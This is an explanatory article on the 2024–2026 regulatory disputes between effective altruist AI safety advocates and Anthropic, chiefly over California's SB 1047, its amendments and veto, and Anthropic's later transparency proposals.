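# Disputes between effective altruist safety advocates and Anthropic over AI regulation

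## The advocates, the company and the laws they disagreed about

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that trains some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, sells access to them under the name Claude, and warns that models like these could one day contribute to a catastrophe. Since 2024 it has been arguing about regulation with safety advocates, who share that concern and press for binding rules against catastrophic AI risk. Anthropic says it wants binding rules too, but the two sides disagree about which rules, whether the state may act before any harm has occurred, and who gets to check a developer's work. Many of the advocates and many of Anthropic's early staff came from the same movement, effective altruism.

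### Effective altruism and its interest in AI

Effective altruism (EA) is the attempt to use evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good, and then to spend it that way. It usually starts from a thought experiment that the philosopher Peter Singer published in 1972. Most people agree that you ought to ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in front of you. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so you ought to make similar sacrifices for people in distant countries. The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, an explainer from the news agency AFP, dates the organised movement to the late 2000s. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance in 2007 to start GiveWell, which studies how much charities achieve. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give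 at least a tenth of their income. Twenty-three people made that promise at the start, and almost 11,500 had by late 2026, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026).

Effective altruism's link to AI comes from comparing causes that compete for the same money. The comparison depends on how much is at stake in each cause and how much difference one more donation would make. Few causes have higher stakes than preventing human extinction. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save about 8,000 of the people now alive, in expectation, before counting anyone yet to be born. Longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in what we do now, adds those people and makes the total enormous. Nobody has a good way to measure how much a particular grant lowers the risk of extinction, which is the argument's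 weak point. But in the early 2010s very few funders paid for work on AI risk, so even a modest estimate of a grant's effect could favour that work.

The worry about AI came largely from a neighbouring movement, rationalism, which grew up online around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Since the 2000s he has argued that an AI far more intelligent than people might kill everyone. Rationalists and effective altruists share so many members and ideas that journalists classify the same people differently. AFP places Yudkowsky among the rationalists, while Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* counts him as a well-known effective altruist. Institutions then began to act on these ideas. Giving What We Can had originally asked for donations against poverty in developing countries, but in 2014 it changed the wording to improving the lives of others, which let members also give to reduce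 catastrophic risks. In 2015, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy began to grant tens of millions of dollars for research on AI's risks and potential. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

### Anthropic and the EA label

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI. They started Anthropic in 2021 and told Vox in 2023 that they had wanted to build a safety-first company from the ground up. Fortune, which dates the founding to 2020, adds that they thought OpenAI was emphasizing commercial products too much.

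Anthropic's founders owe an explanation for building the powerful AI they fear. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, gave Vox the company's explanation, which is that safety research depends on experiments with the most advanced models, and hardly anyone outside well-funded companies can build them. Vox observed that this belief is also rather convenient for a firm that needs to raise billions. The explanation may be both sincere and convenient, and much of the later argument over regulation is about how far outsiders should rely on the founders' intentions when commercial pressure conflicts with them.

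Anthropic is linked to effective altruism mainly through its people. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, signed the Giving What We Can pledge in 2010, as a student. Two other founders, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, have also signed it, as have at least 50 current and former employees, according to Infobae, which cites an analysis by The Wall Street Journal. Karnofsky was once Amodei's roommate and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and a co-founder. He joined the company in January 2025 to help craft safety strategy, Fortune (2025) reported. Some early investors and trustees came from the same circle. Fifty is not a large number for a company with thousands of staff, and a pledge to give away a tenth of one's income doesn't commit anyone to a view on Californian legislation, but the count also leaves out people who share the ideas and never signed.

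Anthropic's leaders do not accept the effective altruist label. Dario Amodei says he is not part of the movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Some effective altruists found this hard to reconcile with her marriage to one of the movement's founders. In a later interview, she compared it to politics, saying that a person can overlap with a political ideology without having a political affiliation.

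The Amodeis have reasons to distance themselves from EA that have little to do with belief. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur now serving 25 years for fraud, was a vocal champion of EA and an early investor in Anthropic. The Trump administration has also targeted the movement, and in September 2026 the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Texas Public Radio reported. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Amodeis are protecting the company's reputation or describing what they believe. "EA-linked" is therefore best used to mean only that many of the founders, early employees and early backers came from the movement, not that Anthropic is an EA organisation.

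### Safety frameworks

Most of the bills in this dispute build on safety frameworks, which the companies first wrote for themselves. A safety framework is a developer's written plan for testing its models for catastrophic risks and acting on the results. Anthropic published an early and influential one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

The original policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It named capabilities that would move a model up a level, such as giving substantial help to someone trying to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. Anthropic committed to testing for those capabilities during training. If a model reached a level for which the safeguards were not ready, the company would hold back the release or pause training until they were. Anthropic has since revised the policy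 several times and changed its commitments, so it matters which version someone cites. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own frameworks.

All of this was voluntary. The developer wrote the plan, ran the tests, judged the results and could rewrite the plan. A law based on such a framework might require only that the developer publish its plan. It might also penalise departures from the plan, set a standard the plan has to meet, or bring in an independent evaluator to check the work. The bills of 2024 to 2026 differ largely in how much of this they require.

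### The advocacy groups

Only some of the organisations that disagreed with Anthropic fit the label "EA groups" fairly well, so it would be a mistake to use it for all of them.

The Center for AI Safety best fits the description of an effective altruist (EA) safety advocate. Dan Hendrycks founded the San Francisco nonprofit after his doctorate at Berkeley, and Time credits it with the May 2023 statement that warned of the risk of extinction from AI. Its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047, the Californian bill over which the dispute began. The parent centre has had EA funding. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) records a grant of $5.16 million to it, and two more followed, the last of which Open Philanthropy (2023) called an "exit grant". There is weaker evidence that the Action Fund has had EA funding. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for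 AI Safety, Action Fund*, an entry in an automatically compiled database, shows $1 million in 2024 from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but it names the Action Fund as the recipient in one place and the parent charity in another. Hendrycks has told journalists that he is not an effective altruist.

Sneha Revanur founded Encode when she was 15, as a youth network called Encode Justice. In an interview for the EA-aligned careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she said that turning unpaid students' energy into results had been difficult (Qureshi, 2026). Encode now describes itself as a small advocacy team. It co-sponsored SB 1047, formally sponsored California's later SB 53, and campaigned for the laws that New York and Illinois later passed. Its funding comes from inside and outside the EA world. Encode's *Donate* page lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn makes many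 of his grants, as well as the Heising-Simons Foundation and Prince Harry and Meghan's Archewell Foundation. Encode refuses money from corporations and from executives at frontier AI companies, but it accepts donations from those companies' rank-and-file employees.

The Secure AI Project, another sponsor of SB 53, has EA ties through its co-founder Nick Beckstead, who used to make grants at Open Philanthropy. Economic Security California Action, which sponsored both Californian bills, has no such ties. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported SB 1047 and counts himself among the AI safety crowd, called the group's parent organisation a generic progressive nonprofit and placed it outside that crowd. It wanted CalCompute, a public computing cluster on which academics could train models without seeking venture capital. The blog surmises that somebody struck a deal to combine the nonprofit's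 goals and the safety crowd's in one bill.

The Future of Life Institute is harder to classify. Tallinn co-founded it, and it shares much of effective altruists' thinking about extinction, but the best-known donations to it came from outside the movement, including $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

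Other groups, including Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI, now want development to stop for much longer than six months. The institute received Open Philanthropy grants in earlier years. PauseAI, a protest movement that began in 2023, has some effective altruist supporters but did not start as a project of the EA funders. Senator Bernie Sanders, who comes from outside the AI safety field and from a quite different political tradition, called in September 2026 for an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

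The coalitions took in more unlikely allies as the bills moved, so a demand that "the advocates" made of a particular bill may owe very little to effective altruism. The screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047. Revanur describes the alliance against federal override of state AI laws as made up of family-first conservatives, Nashville singers and mothers who had lost children to addictive AI companions. Researchers who study algorithmic bias and other present harms have accused the safety groups of distracting legislators with speculation. In *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, published in Transformer, a safety advocate replied that both camps had supported the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI.

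### Why Anthropic, and not OpenAI or Google DeepMind

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind have past ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind before Google bought it. Effective altruists have worked on safety at both laboratories.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 outright. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed the general counsel of Encode, which had earlier opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. A sheriff's deputy served the papers at his home while he was having dinner with his wife. The reasons for the conflict between the advocates and OpenAI were clear. Anthropic, by contrast, asked for changes to SB 1047 and became more favorable to the bill after getting some of them. It accepts much of the advocates' account of the danger, so they cannot easily attribute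 its objections to ignorance. Legislators may also give its objections more weight than those of a company that resists every rule.

Many advocates share the frustration of Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes in detail about AI policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) called Anthropic "a frustrating company" that has made real sacrifices to take bold stands but at other times does deeply disappointing things. Money has intensified the tension. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and its founders have promised 80% of their equity to charity, a commitment that KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts at $112 billion. If even a small part of that reaches AI safety work, some of the groups that lobby against Anthropic's positions could end up applying to its founders for grants.

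### How the bills become law

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is called its author. Outside organisations can act as sponsors, which means they propose the idea, help draft the bill and lobby for it. If the Assembly and the Senate both pass the bill, the governor may sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and the legislature has not done so since around 1980. SB 1047 passed the Senate by 29 votes to 9 and the Assembly by 49 to 15, which was five short of the 54 votes needed for an override in the 80-member Assembly. In New York, the governor can also sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it afterwards.

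Companies and campaigners write to legislators to state their positions on pending bills. A "support if amended" letter sets out the changes the writer wants and offers support if the legislature makes them. Anthropic sent one about SB 1047 in July 2024. Because the support is conditional, such letters are easy to misreport as simple support or opposition.

A federal bill must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate in identical form before it goes to the president. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Congress can override state law on the same subject (preemption), so a federal AI law might remove state rules as well as add national ones. The most important federal texts in these disputes are the FRONTIER Act and an Anthropic draft bill that leaked in 2026, which Mowshowitz describes as a variation on the FRONTIER Act. Unfinished bills lapse when the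 present Congress ends in January 2027. The midterm elections decided who would sit in the next one.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| February 2024 | State Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
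| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, also by Wiener |
| December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act in New York |
| 2026 | Governor JB Pritzker signs SB 315 in Illinois |
| June 2026 | Anthropic publishes its policy framework for regulating frontier AI |
| 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a federal proposal, enters the debate in Washington |
| By late October 2026 | Anthropic's draft federal bill leaks |
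| 3 November 2026 | Voters elect a new House and about a third of the Senate in the midterm elections |

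## Enforcement before harm or liability after it: SB 1047

The July 2024 version of SB 1047 would have let California sue an AI developer for inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. Anthropic objected. It wanted the state to leave most precautions to developers and hold them liable if poor ones led to a catastrophe. It called this a deterrence model. In August the legislature amended the bill, bringing it considerably closer to Anthropic's position. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it for reasons largely unrelated to this disagreement.

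### The bill in July 2024

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), went through many drafts. Anthropic was responding to the draft of 3 July, which applied to "covered models", meaning those whose training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. A developer could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on additional data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

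The bill targeted "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that did something criminal with little human oversight. The bill covered other harms of comparable severity, but not harm from information that people could get without the model.

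The bill required a developer to write a safety and security protocol, its term for a safety framework, before training a covered model. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that a developer who followed it would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The drafters explained only that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The protocol also had to specify tests and the results that would count as reassuring, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The developer had to be able to shut the model down and could not release it while an unreasonable risk remained. From 2028, the developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

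A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have received the protocols, along with annual certificates of compliance signed by a senior executive under penalty of perjury. The Division would also have issued guidance, advised the Attorney General on possible violations and, from 2027, adjusted the computing threshold. Developers would only have had to "consider" its guidance, not follow it, though a developer that ignored it might have struggled to justify that in court.

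Under the July bill, the Attorney General could sue over any breach of these duties. For violations from January 2026, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model right at the threshold, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The state could seek a penalty without showing that anyone had been harmed, but a court could order a developer to shut down or delete a model only if the state showed harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

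An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "a strong framework for effective oversight". Some of the bill's supporters in the safety field were less happy. Legislators had just removed an exemption for models that developers could show lacked dangerous capabilities, and one safety researcher who still favoured the bill thought this made compliance more expensive without making anyone safer.

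### Anthropic's letter of 23 July

Anthropic (2024) set out its position in a letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Hank Dempsey, the company's state and local policy lead, wrote that Anthropic did not support the bill in its current form, but he did not deny that California needed one. He wrote that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, including large-scale misuse and AI systems that act autonomously in destructive ways.

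Under Dempsey's alternative, any company training a model that cost more than $100 million would have to write and publish a protocol, but the state would not prescribe or enforce its contents. Before a catastrophe, the state would only police honesty and transparency. After a catastrophe, a developer would share the liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practices in a way that materially contributed to the harm, even if someone else had misused the model.

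Dempsey's detailed list of amendments still allowed the state to act before harm on three grounds: a developer's failure to develop, publish or implement a protocol, materially false statements about a protocol, and imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety. Anthropic therefore accepted some enforcement before harm, but it wanted to take away the state's power to judge, before anything had gone wrong, whether a protocol was good enough. Under the amendments, if a developer published a weak protocol and followed it fully, the state could not have acted until a catastrophe had happened or was imminent.

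Anthropic wanted to make liability the centre of the law, and its proposal was more demanding than it may look. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts do not blame the manufacturer, which had no realistic way to prevent it. Anthropic argued that AI developers differ because they can, in principle, train a model to refuse, so they have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. Few AI companies were volunteering for such a duty. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* reported that OpenAI, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the opponents who attacked the bill's liability provisions as a threat to innovation.

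Anthropic also wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division. Dempsey called the Division's mandate broad yet vague, and pointed out that state agencies had no firsthand experience of developing frontier models. He worried that the Division might follow a political agenda and end up hurting startups. The existing Government Operations Agency would instead have the power to raise the threshold for covered models, so that the law applied to fewer of them.

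Several of Anthropic's requests concerned what information the state would receive and when. Anthropic wanted developers to have 15 days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents, because it thought the shorter deadline would distract people trying to deal with an incident. It also wanted whistleblower protection to cover only a developer's own employees, and only when they reported false statements or departures from the protocol. Dempsey complained that the existing clause on contractors and subcontractors seemed to include anyone from data labellers to food vendors.

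Anthropic promised to support the bill if the legislature made all of these changes. If it made only some of them, the company "may or may not" do so.

### The argument for deterrence

Anthropic argued that too little was known about AI safety to write detailed rules for it. Regulators can write such rules for aircraft because engineers have a good idea of what prevents crashes, but in AI safety, Dempsey wrote, best practices are still the subject of original research. His main evidence was Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy. Senior people, including Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting it, and the first product launch under the policy still revealed many ambiguities in it.

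If even the developers are still finding out what works, a state that sets standards now will probably get some of them wrong. Companies would then put their effort into complying with the wrong rules, and the law might keep those rules in place after researchers found better ones. Dempsey called protocols "wet clay" and warned against locking in poor practices for the long term.

Anthropic added that developers know more about their models than a new agency would, and that making them pay for catastrophes would give them a motive to use that knowledge. The government would then not have to work out the right precautions in advance.

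The science was immature in 2024, but this supports a narrower conclusion than the one Anthropic drew. SB 1047 had each developer write its own protocol instead of choosing from a list of approved safeguards, and the state could then ask whether the protocol gave reasonable assurance. What counts as reasonable can change as researchers learn more, without any change in the law. The worry about locking in bad practice applies better to the Division's guidance and to the requirement that developers specify their tests before training began. The bill's sponsors later gave way on the timing of tests.

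Immature science is also a problem for deterrence. After a catastrophe, a court would have to decide whether the developer's protocol had fallen short of best practices, which Anthropic said nobody had yet established. The court would decide with hindsight, and a developer can't respond well to a penalty it can't predict. Anthropic expected best practices to emerge once companies had published their protocols and learned from experience. That may be right, but it takes time. In a second letter in August, Anthropic estimated that serious misuse might come in as little as one to three years, and that prescriptive rules might start to make sense in as little as two to three. On those estimates, serious misuse could easily occur before best practices were established.

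A later analysis for the California State Assembly, looking back at SB 1047, quotes a warning that early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence might leave society unprepared. Anthropic's letters address the first danger much better than the second.

Effective altruists disagreed about allowing lawsuits before harm occurred. In one online exchange, a critic of the original bill called such suits one of its biggest problems. Another participant replied that drunk driving is illegal because it risks serious harm, whether or not the driver hits anyone, and that drug companies must test their products before selling them. These examples show that the law often penalises people for creating a risk, but they are less helpful on how to recognise the risk. Police can measure the alcohol in a driver's blood, whereas nobody in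 2024 had a comparably reliable test for whether an AI model was too dangerous to release.

### A developer who cannot pay

A more basic objection to deterrence is that a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose that a developer has $2 billion in assets, and that its model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. But if the catastrophe happens, the developer pays out its $2 billion and goes bankrupt, so its expected liability is only 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million.

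Suppose a $50 million precaution would eliminate the risk. Society ought to want it, since it prevents $100 million of expected harm. But a developer who thinks only about liability won't buy it, because it saves the company just $20 million.

More generally, let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe, *H* the harm it would do and *A* the developer's assets. The expected harm is *p* × *H*, while the expected liability is *p* times the smaller of *H* and *A*. Once the harm exceeds the assets, further harm doesn't increase the developer's incentive to prevent the catastrophe. Deterrence is therefore weakest for the worst catastrophes, and one that killed everyone would leave nobody to sue.

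This calculation overstates what the developer would pay if victims cannot prove what caused the harm, or that a defect in the protocol contributed to it. It also leaves out executives' concern for their reputations, for future profits and, presumably, for not killing people. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could probably cover a $10 billion catastrophe, but not the much larger harms of a bad enough pandemic.

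Whether pre-harm penalties would have done better depends largely on what the model cost to train. If training took $1 billion of computing power, the July bill allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million. If the Attorney General had an even chance of discovering and proving that the precaution was missing, the expected penalty would be $50 million. Together with the $20 million of expected liability, that would give the developer good reason to spend $50 million on the precaution. For a model that cost only $100 million to train, the expected penalty would fall to $5 million, and the developer would still do without the precaution.

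Compulsory insurance might also help. An insurer who had to cover the whole $10 billion would want a premium of at least $100 million, or proof that the developer had taken the precaution. In his August letter, Amodei mentioned insurance regulation and private regulators as possible incentives. Anthropic had not asked for either in its July amendments.

Anthropic's exception for imminent catastrophic risk might have let the state act against some developers who could not pay damages. But the state would have had to know about the risk, and several of Anthropic's other requests would have made it harder to find out. They would have left the state without a specialist office, reduced protection for whistleblowers, and given developers 12 more days to report incidents. Anthropic gave a reason for each request, but together they would have left the state relying heavily on what developers chose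 to publish.

### The August amendments

The bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee in mid-August with many amendments. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, gave the sponsors' reasons for them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final bill, which the California Legislature passed at the end of the month.

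| What Anthropic asked for | What the final bill granted | What it refused |
|---|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or unimplemented protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risk | Penalties on developers for safety violations only after harm or where there is an imminent threat to public safety | The Attorney General could seek an injunction over any violation |
| Leave the contents of the protocol to the company | "Reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" | The protocol still had to meet that standard and cover a list of subjects |
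| Count the quality of the protocol when judging reasonable care after a catastrophe | Quality counts, though not conclusively | Nothing of substance |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Division abolished | The Government Operations Agency took over guidance, thresholds and rules for auditors; the board above it grew from five members to nine |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the state | Redacted publication | The Attorney General received a copy and could demand the full text |
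| Report incidents within 15 days | Nothing | The deadline stayed at 72 hours |
| Narrow the whistleblower clauses | Contractors could use the developer's internal reporting process | Protection for contractors' staff, and for reports of unreasonable risk where nobody had broken a law |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud computing customers | Nothing | The checks stayed |
| Drop uniform pricing rules | Rules dropped | Nothing |
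| Remove references to perjury | References removed | Nothing |
| Ask for less exact and reproducible testing plans | Developers recorded specific tests before release instead of before training | Records still had to let outsiders repeat the tests |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | A $10 million minimum | The 10% rule |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | No explicit mention of deletion or shutdown orders | Courts could still order any relief they thought appropriate |

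Anthropic got most of what it wanted on penalties and the new agency, but much less on the flow of information to the state. The final bill was also stricter than the July draft on one point Anthropic's letter had not raised, because it moved the start of annual audits from 2028 to 2026.

Under the July version of the bill, a court could order a developer to shut down a model only after harm or an imminent threat. The final bill dropped that condition. Calvin presented this as a simplification, because Californian law already reserves injunctions for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so they would have remained hard to get. Even so, the change gave the state some power to stop a developer early, though the state lost most of its power to impose early fines. The power to stop a developer may well be more valuable than the power to fine one when the danger is a catastrophe that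 no developer could pay for.

The switch from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" probably made it easier for developers to defend themselves. Reasonable care, which courts already apply in ordinary negligence cases, concerns how the developer behaved rather than how confident one can be that the model is safe. Calvin explained the change by saying that models can behave in unexpected ways and that nobody could foresee every harm.

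### The letter of 21 August

A week after the amendments, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill now seemed about halfway between the July text and Anthropic's own proposal. He said it had improved enough that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this. Campus Technology called the letter "cautious support", which slightly overstates Amodei's position, since he never asked Newsom to sign the bill.

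Amodei argued that the bill would address two problems. Some companies still had no protocol, and nothing prevented those that had one from misleading the public about it or about their test results. He said the bill would also make clear that developers could share responsibility for foreseeable misuse, which would give them a reason to invest in the science of reducing risk as well as in more powerful models. He conceded that transparency alone would not be enough, since companies could declare very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval.

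Most of Amodei's remaining concerns were about pre-harm enforcement that had survived in other forms. The Government Operations Agency could issue binding rules for auditors, who would check whether developers had taken reasonable care. He feared that a badly run system might draw the audits away from safety. He called the power to seek injunctions "a vector for overreach", although he thought it much narrower than the old enforcement powers. He also repeated Anthropic's complaints about cloud customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the whistleblower clauses. All of this seemed manageable to him if the state showed restraint.

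Safety writers disagreed about the letter. One who supported the bill was very happy to see the letter and thought its concerns were fair, because overeager enforcement could do more harm than good. This writer still wished Anthropic would endorse the bill, and suspected that conflicts of interest partly explained why it hadn't. Another could not see how a company that expected serious danger within one to three years could oppose both enforcement before harm occurred and an agency that would help the government understand what was going on. Someone replied that Anthropic might expect to develop the dangerous capabilities before smaller companies did and to contain them, or might think that only federal security agencies could handle the danger. In either case a California agency would add little, though the person replying was unsure of both explanations.

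Critics also complained that Amodei had written only about misuse, leaving out AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. This is true of the August letter, though Dempsey had mentioned destructive autonomous behaviour in July.

Anthropic had a conflict of interest because the bill would have regulated it. The letters don't show how much this influenced its position. A company that cared only about its own exposure would have had little reason to propose more liability for itself, but it might well have preferred a remote risk of liability to regular supervision.

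### Whether the amendments weakened the bill

Some outside critics were sure that the changes had weakened SB 1047. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* complained that the bill was weaker after Anthropic's suggestions. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reported that industry had won significant concessions, including new limits on lawsuits by the Attorney General. In ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle to try and ‘water down’ California's*, Bruna de Castro e Silva, an AI governance specialist at Saidot, said that companies like Anthropic had used their influence to shift the focus away from strict testing before release.

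That last criticism goes too far. Under the final bill, developers still had to assess a model before release, keep records of the tests and hold the model back if it posed an unreasonable risk. But they no longer faced a fine for neglecting these duties when no harm had followed and none was imminent. This is a considerable loss if companies obey only rules that carry fines. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, thought lawyers would probably scare most companies into complying anyway.

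Cohen was much less forgiving about one passage in the July letter. Dempsey had argued that deterrence should appeal to honest sceptics, who could choose not to guard against catastrophes they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". Cohen called this "jaw-dropping", which is understandable because if a sceptical developer is wrong, most of the people in danger will be outside the company.

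The bill's backers defended the compromise. Calvin wrote that the narrower penalties still protected public safety. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. After the final Senate vote, he called SB 1047 "a light touch, commonsense measure" in his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

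The concessions changed some minds, but SB 1047 might have passed without them. Samuel Hammond, a think-tank fellow who had opposed the bill, now found it very reasonable, and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said the changes further addressed his main worries. But the bill had met little resistance in the legislature before August. It got 49 votes in the Assembly, eight more than it needed, in the vote announced in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Some of those members might have dropped an unamended bill, but there is no good evidence that enough of them would have to defeat it. Supporters mainly feared a veto, which the amendments did not prevent.

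### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His main objection was to its focus on the largest and most expensive models. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that this focus might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied the same strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules that were based on empirical analysis of AI capabilities and could keep pace with the technology.

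Newsom's complaint about small models is strange, because he was criticising SB 1047 for a limit that both its supporters and its opponents had wanted. Critics had worried that the bill would burden startups and independent developers, and its sponsors had responded by exempting anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning. Amodei had counted it in the bill's favour that it would largely spare smaller developers. Newsom had a better argument for regulating how models are used, at least for harms such as biased decisions about jobs or loans. It is less clear how rules on high-risk uses would help against a terrorist who wants a biological weapon, since he is unlikely to comply with them.

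Newsom agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he called for safety protocols, proactive guardrails and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He also accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. He did not endorse the case for deterrence, and his position on timing is closer to the advocates' than to Anthropic's, though his insistence on adaptable rules is closer to Amodei's letter.

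In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener summarised the governor's complaints as "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He called it absurd to suggest that the bill had no basis in evidence, and said he would have welcomed Newsom's input while there was still time to change it. The veto left developers with voluntary commitments, which in his view "rarely work out well for the public".

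The sponsors were just as disappointed. Calvin called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety". Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, blamed the power of a wealthy technology industry. Industry opponents had lobbied hard, but Newsom did not say in his message how much that influenced him. Wiener promised to work with the governor's advisers on new safeguards in the next session, and in 2025 he introduced SB 53.

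## Disclosure duties: Anthropic's targeted transparency proposal

In the year after Newsom's veto, Anthropic switched from asking for a law based on liability to asking for one based on disclosure. Its July 2025 proposal would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and test results, follow what they published, and tell the truth about it. Anthropic was asking for considerably less than it had two years earlier, and the proposal would not require outsiders to check the developers' work.

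### From 2023 to 2025

In June 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, was collecting advice on how to hold AI developers to account. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* recommended requiring developers to disclose how they test their models and what they find, though not always to the public. It also recommended that developers register large training runs with their government in advance and let outsiders attack a model in search of weaknesses (red teaming) before its release. If a model exceeded an agreed risk threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators.

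Some of these ideas depended on work that nobody had done yet, such as agreeing on a risk threshold. Anthropic also wanted good outside red teams to exist before the law required them, because most people with the necessary skills worked at the laboratories. But a confidential register of training runs did not depend on better science, and Anthropic suggested 10^26 operations as a starting point, the figure that later appeared in SB 1047.

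In *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months but was vaguer about what they should do. It proposed that companies publish their safety frameworks and risk evaluations, with "some mechanism" to verify their statements. Anthropic repeated Amodei's concession to Newsom that transparency alone would not be enough. It suggested that regulators might name the threats a framework must address, or set standards for it to meet, but did not choose between these options.

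The July 2025 proposal included neither a way to verify statements nor an incentive to adopt a strong framework.

| | June 2023 | October 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Test methods and results, in confidence where necessary | Safety frameworks and risk evaluations | Safety frameworks, test summaries and certificates of compliance |
| Outside checks | Red teaming before release; third-party auditors | An unspecified way to verify statements | None |
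| Standard for precautions | A risk threshold and industry standards, once research allowed | Several options, including standards set by regulators | A list of subjects to cover |
| Power to stop a model | Halt above the threshold if safeguards are inadequate | None | None |
| Notice of training runs | Confidential register | None | None |

Anthropic described the 2025 proposal as an interim step while industry, governments and academics developed proper standards, which it thought could take months to years. Politics probably also influenced the proposal. Axios called transparency a light-touch approach and noted that the Trump administration was not interested in strict rules.

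### What the July 2025 framework contained

Anthropic explained the proposal in a post, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), and set out the provisions in its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*. They would apply to companies developing frontier models, which Anthropic would define by some combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. The provisions contain no figures, but in the post Anthropic mentioned two cutoffs it had discussed internally: annual revenue of about $100 million, or research or capital spending of about $1 billion a year. A spending cutoff would cover a laboratory that spends billions before it has a product to sell.

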